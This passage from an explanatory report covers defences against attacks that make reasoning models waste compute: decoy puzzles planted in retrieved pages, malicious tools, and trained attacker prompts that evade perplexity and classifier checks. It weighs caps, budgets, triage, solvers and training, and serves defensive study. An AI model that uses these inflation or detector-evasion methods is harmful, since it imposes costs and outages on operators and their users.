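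Other companies have described their settings similarly. In their 2025 documentation, Anthropic described Claude's thinking budget as a target rather than a strict limit, and Google warned that Gemini might exceed its budget.

A low reasoning-effort setting gives little protection. In Kumar and colleagues' decoy tests, it halved o1's reasoning under attack, but o1 still produced about 14 times as much as it did for normal questions at the same setting. Lower effort also reduces answer quality, as DeepSeek's benchmark figures for V4.1-Flash showed.

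Settings can also interact badly. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a developer reported that when they asked for no reasoning and capped the response at 100 tokens, the model spent all 100 on reasoning. Without the cap, it did no reasoning and answered normally. This is one user's report about one model, but operators can check for the same problem by comparing the token counts in their usage records with their settings.

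OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode, which does more work on each request and bills for all of it. The mode is separate from the effort setting, so a request can use it even at low effort. If an application lets anonymous users choose either setting, an attacker can easily raise the cost of each request.

### Time limits and time slices

The same time limit allows different numbers of tokens on different models. On the zebra puzzles of Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged at least 8,900 tokens a minute and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 2,000. Five minutes would therefore allow at least 44,000 tokens on Claude and about 10,000 on DeepSeek.

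The same time limit also allows fewer tokens when a server is busy, because each token takes longer. An attacker who slows the server can make ordinary requests time out. A time limit saves money only if it stops the model from generating. If the application merely stops waiting, the model may keep producing tokens that the operator has to pay for.

Time limits make the most sense where delay is the main harm, as with the robots that Han and colleagues slowed with signs. If no decision arrives in time, the robot's control software can default to a safe action, such as stopping.

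Servers can also divide their time among requests without ending any response early. Li and colleagues tested this on a server with eight Ascend processors, running a 70-billion-parameter model. The server normally handled requests in order of arrival. Under the new scheme, each request could generate up to 1,024 tokens before the server paused it, stored its state and moved it to the back of the queue. A normal answer of 1,000 tokens finishes in its first turn, while a response of 20,000 tokens needs 20 turns.

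Time slices can speed up answers to short questions but delay answers to difficult ones. As a simplified example, suppose that the server handles one turn at a time and that ten hostile requests are waiting, each of which needs 20 turns. If a user then asks a question that needs one turn, the server finishes the answer after 201 turns in order of arrival, but after only 11 with time slices. If a user instead asked a question that needs 20 turns just before the hostile requests arrived, the answer is ready after 20 turns in order of arrival. With time slices it takes 210, because the server keeps pausing it to work on the others.

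In the test, time slices similarly kept the service running against a single attacker, but legitimate tasks with long outputs, such as mathematics and robot planning, were often interrupted and slowed significantly. Li and colleagues warn that several attackers at once could still fill the queue and make everyone wait.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what happened to long responses. Its description of the method says that the server paused them and resumed them later, but its results section says that the server ended them at the 1,024-token limit. Li and colleagues' conference slides support the first account. If the server did end the responses, some of the benefit came from an ordinary length cap.

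Time slices also leave the total number of tokens unchanged, so they protect other users' access to a shared server but don't lower a bill based on tokens. Paused requests may still take up memory, depending on where the server stores their state.

### Limits on tool calls

An agent needs further limits because a cap on each response does not limit the number of responses. In Forcepoint's simulation of a poisoned source, the unprotected research agent made 500 tool calls, which cost $10. Forcepoint also tested an agent with a maximum number of calls, a limit on how far the agent could follow one topic into another, and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when its tasks multiply too quickly. According to SC Media, the protected agent made one call, which cost two cents.

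The size of the gap depends on the parameters Forcepoint chose. The protected agent had all three limits at once, so the result does not show which mattered. It also does not show whether an agent with these settings could still do useful research. A harmless article may suggest several topics worth following, and an agent that stops after one call can't follow any of them.

Limits on depth are weaker than they look. If every source suggests *b* new topics and the agent follows them to a depth of *d*, the total number of calls is

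calls = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

With five topics per source and a depth of three, the agent makes 156 calls, which cost $3.12 at two cents each. An attacker who lists ten topics instead of five raises the total to 1,111 calls and $22.22 without breaking the depth limit. A limit on the total number of calls prevents this.

A limit on the number of calls can also fail, because calls vary widely in how many tokens they use. Zhou and colleagues' malicious tools could draw up to 98,304 output tokens from only six responses, and few operators would set a limit below six calls. A token or spending budget for the whole run limits both many small steps and a few large ones.

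Vendors now sell software that enforces such budgets. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a module from the security company Portal26 sets token budgets for individual agents, workflows or whole organisations. The module slows agents that approach their budget and can pause or stop those that exceed it.

### Slow growth over a session

Limits on single requests miss costs that build up gradually. SC Media quotes an example from OWASP's 2026 list in which a session's cost per turn rises from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 on turn 100, as the agent rereads the growing conversation. No single turn is expensive enough to trigger a limit, but many such sessions can cost hundreds of dollars.

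OWASP's two figures leave the path between them open. If the cost rises by the same amount each turn, as it would when every turn adds the same amount of text, the totals are as follows:

| Turn | Cost of the turn | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| 25 | $0.12 | $1.54 |
| 50 | $0.25 | $6.22 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $25.05 |

A limit of $1 per request would never take effect in this session, but a limit of $5 per session would end it at turn 45. Without a session limit, 20 sessions would cost about $500. At $4 per million input tokens, the rise in cost corresponds to about 1,260 new tokens per turn, an ordinary size for a tool result.

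Long reasoning traces can add to this growth. Starting with GPT-5.6, some OpenAI models by default receive the available reasoning from earlier turns along with the conversation. If a decoy task triggers a long trace on one turn, that trace can therefore take up room on later turns. Developers can limit the model to reasoning from the current turn, though it then loses some useful continuity.

Per-user quotas limit the total loss to the number of accounts times the quota, which helps only if accounts are hard to create. They fail against planted text, which spreads the extra reasoning over so many innocent users that no single user's usage looks unusual.

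To notice this, an operator needs a limit on total spending and records that link costs to their source. Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap for each access key and records of how much each user, key and tool consumes. Invicti explains that OWASP's 2026 list also calls for controls that take tokens into account, because limiting the number of requests is no longer enough on its own.

### Rules that watch the trace

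All the limits so far end the reasoning at a preset point. A stopping rule instead monitors the reasoning and is meant to end it once more would be useless. In the tests on six open models described earlier, 41 to 74 percent of the reasoning on ordinary questions was redundant, so a stopping rule could in principle prevent a lot of unnecessary reasoning. A real rule would prevent less, because it has to be applied before the model's next steps are known.

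The simplest rules look for repetition. Li and colleagues tested one that counts how often each sequence of four tokens recurs within a sliding window of recent text. If sequences recur too often, the server ends the response. Such a rule can catch a model that repeats the same sentence, but *ThinkTrap*'s prompts mostly led to responses that repeated ideas in different words.

The rule gave little protection. The service collapsed after only several tens of hostile prompts, which an attacker sending ten a minute would reach in a few minutes. It was also slower from the start, because the detector had to inspect every user's output. A second language model might recognise repeated ideas more reliably, but Li and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive to run during every response.

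Other rules use confidence. The server interrupts the trace at intervals, prompts the model for a provisional answer, and ends the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high enough probability or keeps repeating it. If each check takes 20 tokens and the server makes one every 256 tokens, a trace of 20,000 tokens needs 78 checks, which add about 8 percent to the token count.

Confidence rules work best on easy questions that a model has already solved. Experiments by Dang and colleagues suggest that once a model has given a first answer to a simple question, it can skip much of its remaining reasoning without losing accuracy. But an attacker will choose inputs on which the model does not become confident. The model may not settle on an answer to a hard zebra puzzle until near the end of its reasoning, and may never settle on one if a question is missing a premise. The rule might never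 take effect on these inputs, so the operator still needs a cap.

A rule based on doubt would instead stop the model when it writes in its trace that information is missing, then ask it to abstain or request the missing fact. Fan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 usually expressed such doubt very early in its traces for incomplete problems, so this rule could prevent a lot of unnecessary reasoning.

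The rule could also stop the model on questions it could have answered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falsely claimed in long proofs that conditions were missing, so a rule that trusted its first mention of missing information might have cut off nearly every valid proof. A safer version would have the model name the missing fact, then check whether the question contains it.

Zhang and colleagues describe other methods. Some look for repetitive patterns in the model's internal state instead of its text, and one makes the model more likely to stop by raising the probability of the end marker. They point out that most methods for shortening reasoning aim to save money on normal requests, and that few defend against someone trying to prolong it. The savings reported for ordinary questions are a poor guide to performance under attack, because an attacker who knows the stopping rule can look for inputs that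 don't trigger it.

Most customers of commercial models can't use these rules. OpenAI does not return the text of the reasoning through its API, so only OpenAI could stop its models based on that text.

### When the budget runs out

If a service shuts down once it has spent its daily budget, an attacker can use up the budget to cause an outage that the attack alone would not have caused. Elik Etzion, a partner at the Israeli investment fund AlphaDrive, made this argument about AI security products in October 2026, in an article summarised in Vietnamese by Báo Mới's *Nguy cơ tấn công mạng mới từ chi phí bảo mật*. An attacker could flood such a product with false alarms until it reached its spending limit, then begin the real attack while it was switched off.

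The objection is strong against a single limit shared by all users. With a daily budget of $500 and hostile requests that cost 40 cents each, an attacker needs 1,250 requests to shut the service down, less than one a minute. Limits on each request and each account make this harder. A cap of 8,000 tokens per request reduces the cost of each to 16 cents, so the attacker needs 3,125 requests. If each account can also spend no more than $5 a day, the attacker needs 100 accounts. The operator could also reserve part of the budget for established customers, so that new accounts can't use up all of it.

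Etzion suggests reducing the service instead of stopping it. When money runs low, a security product could switch to a cheaper model or to rule-based detection. He also recommends limits on repeated processing and contracts that specify in advance who pays the costs of an attack. As an investor in the field, he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his advice is sensible for other services too. A shop's AI assistant, for example, could keep answering questions about opening hours from a stored list while queuing anything more complicated.

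Budgets can also run out without an attacker. Etzion cites a case recorded by the investment firm ICONIQ in which an automated process that should have cost 10 cents per run cost more than $1.50 because the system kept reprocessing and correcting its results. A limit of twice the expected cost would have stopped this process, which was working badly but not under attack. Alerts set well below the limit give staff time to find out whether a process is working badly or under attack.

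An attacker may want a system to fall back to a cheaper model. If they know that a security product switches to a weaker model after a certain amount of work, they can trigger the switch and then send an input that the weaker model is likely to miss. The fallback should therefore have fewer permissions. For example, an agent on a reduced budget could still read files and answer questions, but wait for a person's approval before it sends money or deletes anything.

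### Less reasoning and other attacks

Another objection is that shorter reasoning may make a model easier to manipulate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini in several ways, including with instructions hidden in web pages, and varied how much the models reasoned. In many of the tests, the attacks' success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased. Longer reasoning is not always safer, though, because some attacks trap a model in unproductive reasoning, which the paper calls "nerd sniping".

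The later paper *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2025) reports another exception. Longer reasoning also made several open models more robust, but only if attackers had no access to the reasoning trace. When the trace was exposed, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because a longer trace has more places where something harmful can appear.

Laddha and colleagues' results on conflicting instructions are consistent with the main finding, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed a stated order of priority much more often with reasoning on. A model that often ignores that order is also more likely to obey an instruction planted in a document.

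The objection applies most to budgets that make the model answer after less thought, such as a low effort setting or a rule that forces an early answer. A hard cap ends the response, so the user gets no answer, but the model also doesn't act on a half-considered one. This protects agents only partly, because an agent may already have sent a message or changed a file before a later step hits the cap.

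Switching reasoning off is also a much bigger change than lowering a cap from 64,000 to 8,000 tokens, which doesn't affect most ordinary requests. Nobody appears to have measured how caps of that size affect resistance to planted instructions. An operator who lowers the effort setting or adds a fallback model can test resistance by running the same hostile documents before and after the change.

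## Can costly inputs be caught before the model reasons?

Operators can catch some inputs that would take a lot of compute before the model starts to reason, mainly those that call for a clarifying question or a different tool. A check that takes little compute can detect that a request lacks a fact, and a conventional program can solve a Sudoku. Detectors for hostile prompts do much worse. When Liu and colleagues ran two input checks on prompts from their trained attacker, 99.8 percent got through.

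Input triage is a check that runs before full reasoning and uses little compute. It decides how an application handles a request and how much effort the request gets.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to an office-supply shop's AI assistant: "I'd like to return half the pencils I ordered. How much will I get back, or should I keep them for next term?" Her account shows two orders of 6 boxes each, at $12 a box.

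The application first checks whether the request has a single answer. A small model, limited to a few words of output, flags that "half" could mean 3 boxes from the latest order or 6 boxes from both. The shop's records don't show which the customer means, so the assistant asks her, and she replies that she means 6.

The refund is now just arithmetic, so an ordinary program calculates it as $64 (6 boxes at $12, less an $8 collection fee). Whether to keep the pencils is a matter of judgement, so that question goes to the reasoning model, with a budget of 2,000 tokens.

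To answer, the model needs next term's prices from a supplier's website. The application sets the budget based on the customer's own words before it opens that page. If somebody has hidden a Sudoku there, the shop may still pay for some useless reasoning, but at most 4 cents at $20 per million output tokens.

### Asking for the missing fact

The experiments on missing premises support the first step fairly well. Conventional models often abstained quickly, and in tests by Gu, Li and colleagues, two reasoning models wrote much less on incomplete questions when instructed to check for missing information first. Without that instruction, though, the same models often failed to detect that information was missing, so a check of this kind will probably miss many incomplete questions.

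It will also raise false alarms, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in long proofs. A service that refused requests on such evidence would turn away customers with valid problems. If it asks a question instead, the customer only has to point to the sentence that contains the fact. The application can avoid some of these questions by first checking its own records for the fact.

An agent that works overnight has nobody to ask, so it should set the request aside or state its assumption and continue with a low limit on its reasoning. A hostile user could answer every question with another vague question, so after asking one or two, the assistant should give a short conditional answer, such as a refund of $28 for 3 boxes or $64 for 6.

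Kumar and colleagues think the genetic search in *Inducing Overthink* produces visibly mangled inputs that a consistency check would easily catch, though they report no test of one. A valid Sudoku would pass any such check because nothing in it is missing or contradictory.

### Sending puzzles to a solver

For problems with a known algorithm, a program can replace most of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.5 with two sets of 30 puzzles from their own attack. These are the average numbers of tokens:

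| Puzzle | Without solver | With solver | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 27,766 | 810 | 97% |
| Zebra | 31,478 | 5,026 | 84% |
| Average | 29,622 | 2,918 | 90% |

GPT-5.5 has a standing instruction to call the solver for Sudoku and zebra puzzles, even if the user asks it to work by hand. A second model call then copies the puzzle into a fixed format without solving it. A Sudoku becomes a grid with zeros for the blanks, and a zebra puzzle becomes a list of houses, attributes and clues. The zebra puzzles probably used more tokens because the model had to copy out every clue.

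The solver runs on the application's own machine, and the application sends the result straight to the user, because the model might explain it at length and undo much of the saving. If a user asks for the steps, the solver provides a short list. If GPT-5.5 fails to call the solver, the application can recognise the puzzle and call the solver anyway.

A solver can also test whether a puzzle is well posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution, and the tool has an option for this check. If it finds no solution, the clues contradict each other, and if it finds several, a clue is missing. A language model might write thousands of tokens before reaching either conclusion.

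The translation is the weak point, because if the model drops or misreads a clue, the solver will solve the wrong puzzle. Yang and colleagues report the savings but not how often the answers were right, or how often the tool mistakenly took over an ordinary request.

The 90 percent figure also applies only to puzzles that the tool was built for. The tool has no route for graph colouring, for example, which also led GPT-5.5 to write long responses. An operator can add solvers, but an attacker can then switch to another type of problem. A general tool for running code covers far more types, but the model decides whether to use it, and the tests on OpenAI's website suggest that a prompt can persuade it not to.

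Routing has an advantage over detection in that the application doesn't need to know who sent the puzzle or why. It sends an attacker's Sudoku and an honest user's Sudoku to the same solver, and the honest user gets an answer sooner.

### Estimating the length in advance

The remaining requests need a reasoning budget, which would be easy to set if the operator knew how long the model would reason. Operators could partly predict this with a small network like the one Liu and colleagues built for their attack. The main model has to read the prompt anyway, so an operator who runs that model could get an estimate with almost no extra computation.

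But on new prompts, the network's estimates accounted for only about 31 percent of the variation in length (a correlation of 0.56, squared). The test also left out responses that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, so it does not show how well the network recognises the longest responses, which a defender most needs to predict. The network might do better on a mix of puzzles and ordinary questions. All the prompts were puzzles written by a language model, and it may be easier to tell a puzzle from a question about opening hours than to rank two puzzles by response length.

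Zhang and colleagues describe other methods that set the reasoning budget by the difficulty of the request. One method, for models that also process images, uses step-by-step reasoning only when the model is uncertain. These rules save money on ordinary requests but could help an attacker. A hostile puzzle is difficult, and an ill-posed question may well leave the model uncertain, so both would get the most reasoning. An operator can safely use such a rule to reduce the budget for easy requests, but any increase above the normal budget should depend on who is asking and what the service is for.

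### Screening retrieved text

Decoys planted in retrieved pages require a separate check because the user's question is ordinary. Kumar and colleagues first tried Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, three guardrails (programs that screen text for attacks). None flagged the decoys. Guardrails look for signs such as forbidden content or strange strings of characters, and a planning problem contains neither.

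The researchers then had GPT-4o filter the retrieved text, keeping only what was relevant to the question. In a separate test, a model paraphrased the text. They used the long stories of MuSR, on which the model normally wrote 540 reasoning tokens and got 60 percent of the answers right:

| Defence | General decoy, tokens | General decoy, accuracy | Page-specific decoy, tokens | Page-specific decoy, accuracy |
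|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,710 | 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Filtering | 3,030 | 0% | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed completely against the general decoy. The model still wrote more than five times its normal amount, and its answers dealt only with the decoy. The most likely explanation is that the filter kept the puzzle and removed the story. The decoy is presented as essential to the user's question, and GPT-4o may have treated it that way.

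Against the page-specific decoy, the filter prevented the extra reasoning but halved the accuracy, as the attack intends, because the filter removed facts along with the puzzle. (The paper's text gives an accuracy of 40 percent here instead of 30.)

Paraphrasing did better, eliminating the extra reasoning from the general decoy and reducing accuracy by only ten points. With the page-specific decoy, the model still wrote about 1.5 times its normal amount. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested are largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for paraphrasing. But the results are weak evidence. With no defence, accuracy rose from 60 to 100 percent under attack, which should not happen, and every accuracy in the table is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample.

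Paraphrasing can also cost as much as the attack. The Wikipedia articles in FreshQA take up more than 7,000 tokens. Rewriting one at $20 per million output tokens costs 14 cents, the same as the extra reasoning in the earlier example of a planted puzzle. The operator pays this for harmless pages too. A model at a tenth of the price would reduce this to 1.4 cents. The operator can also store the rewritten page and reuse it for later questions. This makes the most sense for popular pages, which are also the most attractive to attackers.

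Kumar and colleagues also suggest a defence they did not test, which is to choose the reasoning effort from the user's question alone. If the retrieved text also influences the choice, an attacker can write a page that makes the task look difficult. If the application used the question to set a hard limit of 2,000 tokens, the strongest decoy against GPT-5 would waste 4 cents instead of 31, at $20 per million output tokens. The user might then get no answer, so the application should try once more without the page.

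### What the detectors looked for

Liu and colleagues used two input checks, and blocked a prompt if either one flagged it. The first measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds the wording:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the *i*th token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 1,000. The researchers calculated the probabilities with GPT-2, a small, older model, and flagged any prompt with a perplexity above the highest they found among SimpleQA questions.

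For the second check, GPT-4o read the prompt and classified it as normal or malicious. Its instructions described malicious prompts as ones with unsolvable constraints, infinite loops, gibberish or hidden impossible requirements. A third check, on the output, had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the response and look for circular reasoning or loops without progress. The target was Qwen3-32B. These are the shares that the checks flagged:

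| Source of prompts | Input checks | Output check | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CatAttack | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| OverThink decoys | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained attacker | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Engorgio, an older attack, produces gibberish, which a perplexity filter is meant to catch. The trained attacker writes fluent English, so the filter has little to detect. Perplexity measures how natural the wording is, which has little to do with how long the problem takes to solve. For example, changing "left" to "right" in one clue of a zebra puzzle may make the puzzle impossible while hardly changing its perplexity.

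GPT-4o had a difficult task because recognizing that a puzzle has unsolvable constraints generally requires trying to solve it, which is the work triage is meant to avoid. Its instructions also listed puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal. The output check had a similar problem, since the first 2,000 tokens of a 20,000-token trace can look like sensible progress. The check flagged 1.3 percent of responses to hostile inputs and 1.1 percent of responses to AIME competition problems, so it barely distinguished between them.

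The combined checks missed 98.4 percent of the trained attacker's prompts, even though its training did not reward evading detectors. Including the detector in that training might raise the miss rate further.

The exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions, without a perplexity filter, and it flagged 6 of 30 *ReasoningBomb* prompts and 15 of 30 CatAttack prompts. If the true detection rate for *ReasoningBomb* were 0.2 percent, flagging six of 30 by chance would be almost impossible. The two groups may have used different prompts or different versions of GPT-4o. In both tests, at least 80 percent of the *ReasoningBomb* prompts went undetected.

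A check written for one service could do better. An office-supply shop, for example, has no need to solve Sudokus, so its check could answer every request unrelated to the business with a short standard reply, without judging the sender's motives. An attacker would then have to disguise the puzzle, perhaps as a question about dividing pencils among schools.

Operators can also look for repeated prompts. Rewarding the trained attacker for variety makes this harder, because it reduced the average similarity between prompts from 0.99 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Liu and colleagues discuss caching as a defence against repetition, but the cache they describe only avoids processing the prompt again. To avoid repeating the reasoning as well, a service has to store the finished answer.

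### Most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 90 percent of hostile requests but also flags 2 percent of normal ones. In a million requests, the numbers are:

| | Hostile | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |

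Only 4.3 percent of the flagged requests are hostile. If *p* is the share of all requests that are hostile (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of normal requests that it flags, then

hostile share of flagged requests = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For half of the flagged requests to be hostile, *f* would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.09 percent. The base rate matters just as much. If 10 percent of requests were hostile, as they might be during an attack, 83 percent of the requests flagged by the same detector would be hostile. At the original base rate, that share would be 1 percent if the detector caught only 20 percent of hostile requests, the detection rate in the test by Yang and colleagues.

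At the prices in the earlier example, blocking all the flagged requests would save 40 cents on each of 900 hostile ones, or $360. It would also turn away 19,980 normal requests, and few businesses would refuse that many to save the equivalent of 1.8 cents for each.

A smaller token budget saves nearly as much with less harm. If the operator limits flagged requests to 2,000 tokens, a hostile one costs 4 cents instead of 40, and the operator saves $324. Normal answers average 1,000 tokens in this example, so most would still fit. If 5 percent of the flagged normal requests need more, about 1,000 users get an unfinished answer and can ask the assistant to continue. The share could be higher, since a detector of costly prompts will tend to flag the harder normal requests.

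If something in the request is unclear, asking a clarifying question is even cheaper. A 100-token question costs 0.2 cents, or about $42 for all 20,880 flagged requests. A simple script that sends prompts and never replies would not get past the question. Blocking makes more sense when the operator has other evidence, such as an account that has sent hundreds of flagged requests, or during an attack that has raised the base rate.

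### The price of checking

An operator pays for triage on every request, including the 999 in 1,000 that are harmless. In the same example, the detector saves 36 cents on 0.09 percent of all requests, an average of $0.0003 per request. Just reading a 100-token prompt with the main model costs $0.0004, so using that model for triage would lose money. A model that costs a tenth as much could read 200 tokens, including its instructions, and write 20 for about $0.0001.

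Longer verdicts also make screening more expensive. Yang and colleagues let GPT-4o write up to 1,024 tokens about each prompt, including a reason and a confidence score. At $20 per million tokens, that could cost as much as answering a normal question.

Catching honest mistakes may justify the cost of checking inputs better than catching attacks does. If 5 percent of normal requests lack a necessary fact, and a check finds half of them and saves 2,000 tokens each time, it saves an average of $0.001 per request, three times what the detector saves by catching attackers.

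The check also needs its own limits, or it becomes the easiest part of the system to attack. A reasoning model asked whether a puzzle is solvable may start solving it. Yang and colleagues limited the stages of their solver route to 2,048 tokens for the model that calls the tool, 8,192 tokens and 300 seconds for the translation, and 180 seconds for the solver.

These limits are high for a busy service. A solver finishes ordinary Sudokus quickly, but an attacker could look for problems that take the full 180 seconds. If each run uses one processor core, sending one such problem per second would occupy 180 cores. When a check reaches its limit, the application should pass the request on with the smallest budget. If it granted the full budget, an attacker could get past triage by overloading it.

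## Can models be trained to stop?

Training can make models reason more briefly and decline more of the questions that have no answer. But the published results come almost entirely from benchmark questions, and nobody appears to have shown that the gains persist when someone is trying to prolong the reasoning. As a side effect, a trained model may also stop too early on hard problems or decline questions it could have answered.

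Researchers keep trying to train models to stop because training could reduce how much the model reasons. Budgets and triage don't change the model, and triage adds a check to every request.

### A price on every token

The simplest method is the length penalty described earlier, which subtracts λ × tokens from a correctness score of 1 or 0. Suppose that λ is 0.00002, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.02, and that a model can work on two invented problems either briefly or at length:

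| Problem | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, short trace | 500 | 95% | 0.94 |
| Easy, long trace | 2,000 | 97% | 0.93 |
| Hard, short trace | 5,000 | 30% | 0.20 |
| Hard, long trace | 25,000 | 50% | 0.00 |

Training favours the short trace for both problems. The short trace uses 1,500 fewer tokens on the easy problem and lowers accuracy by two percentage points, but on the hard one it lowers accuracy by 20 points. Reducing the token penalty λ doesn't solve this. Each extra 1,000 tokens adds 1.3 points on the easy problem and only 1 point on the hard one, so any λ high enough to shorten the easy trace also shortens the hard one.

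*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares variants of a length penalty on five benchmarks. A "static" penalty cut the average response from 5,726 tokens to 2,250 but also lowered average accuracy from 52.5 to 49.1 percent. Accuracy fell most, from 32.5 to 25.2 percent, on the benchmark with the longest responses. On another benchmark, responses shrank by two thirds and accuracy rose slightly, which means much of that reasoning had been unnecessary. A different variant shortened responses by only 18 percent on average and raised accuracy by about one point.

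A uniform penalty per token also sets a length beyond which even a correct answer isn't worth producing. In the invented example, a correct answer that takes more than 50,000 tokens gets less reward than an immediate wrong one. A model that followed this penalty exactly would give up on the zebra puzzles of Yang and colleagues, which took 76,362 tokens on average. It would also give up on any legitimate problem that takes as long, the same drawback as a hard cap.

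Some developers already reward brevity. *Gold-Switch* (2025) reports that the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 did so during its reinforcement learning. The later Kimi K2.6 still averaged 75,354 tokens on Yang and colleagues' Sudokus, although its developers may have trained it differently.

### Length on request

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the operator choose a length for each request instead of fixing one price during training. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to about 40,000 math problems, with random targets between 100 and 4,000. They then trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward:

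reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − tokens|

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.94 if it takes 1,200 tokens and 0.10 if it takes 4,000. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.

The average response length was within about 3 percent of the target on mathematics, but 20 to 40 percent off on other subjects. Because these figures use averages, short responses can offset long ones, and a defender cares most about the longest.

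With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a method that interrupts the reasoning from outside, often in the middle of a step. Overall, it scored about one point lower than the same model trained without length targets, mostly because of competition problems that can take very long traces. This kind of training could therefore make a low cap less harmful to honest users.

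Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version that treats the length target as a maximum. A correct answer earns about half the full reward if it uses the whole allowance, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. This version matched the accuracy of the model without length targets and often needed fewer tokens than the exact version, sometimes half as many.

A wrong answer gets no reward under this second scheme, however long it is. The model therefore has no direct incentive to be brief on a problem it can't solve, which is where an attacker would want it to keep going. It may still be brief because its training started from the exact version, but that brevity depends on an instruction in the prompt. Hostile text could contain a different instruction, so an operator would still need a hard cap.

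### Penalties that follow the difficulty

Newer methods penalize length less where long reasoning is useful. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes one of them, ALP, which adjusts the weight of the penalty to the difficulty of the question. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalizes only the tokens that come after the first correct answer in the trace. If a model solves a hard problem after 20,000 tokens and then checks the solution for another 5,000, the penalty applies only to those 5,000.

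Both ideas suit honest users better than a uniform penalty, but they may not help with ill-posed questions. If training measures difficulty by how often the model fails, an unanswerable question is rated hardest and gets the smallest penalty. A penalty that starts only after a correct answer would never apply to such a question, unless the training counts abstention as correct. On a valid but laborious puzzle, that penalty would teach the model to shorten only the checking it does after finding the solution, which may be a small part of the trace.

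Some earlier methods of this kind are also prone to a collapse in response length or in the training itself, according to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) notes that little research has examined which kinds of reasoning such training removes. This matters because a model could save tokens by dropping useful checks as well as useless ones.

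### Reasoning training and abstention

Ordinary reasoning training makes models worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. On average, two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less than the conventional models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

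To find out which stage of training was responsible, they tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. The early stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context, where it got worse. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, reduced abstention. This fits Tong and colleagues' finding that training only on answerable problems discourages good replies to incomplete ones.

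Abstention hardly changed between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. This is mildly good news for defenders, because a smaller reasoning budget won't necessarily make a model worse at abstaining.

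The models generally had high precision, meaning they were usually right when they abstained. A system prompt that described when to abstain made them do so more often without a significant loss of precision. But the benchmark scores only final answers, not the length of the reasoning. Its automatic judge was right 88 percent of the time in a manual check.

Some evidence suggests that training could fix the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, training may mainly need to teach models to decline problems they already register as unsolvable.

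### Adding questions without answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the most direct fix, which is to train models on unanswerable problems. They started with about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87 percent of the changes sound, so about one in eight of the altered problems may have trained models to respond incorrectly.

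In the main experiment, altered problems replaced 10 percent of the training set. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The model earned 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. The unanswerable test questions are word problems written by people, and the answerable ones come from AMC 2023, an American mathematics competition:

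| Model | Declined unanswerable, ordinary | Declined unanswerable, mixed | AMC accuracy, ordinary | AMC accuracy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Three of the four models learned to decline. The smallest needed a mixture with 30 percent unanswerable problems before it declined often.

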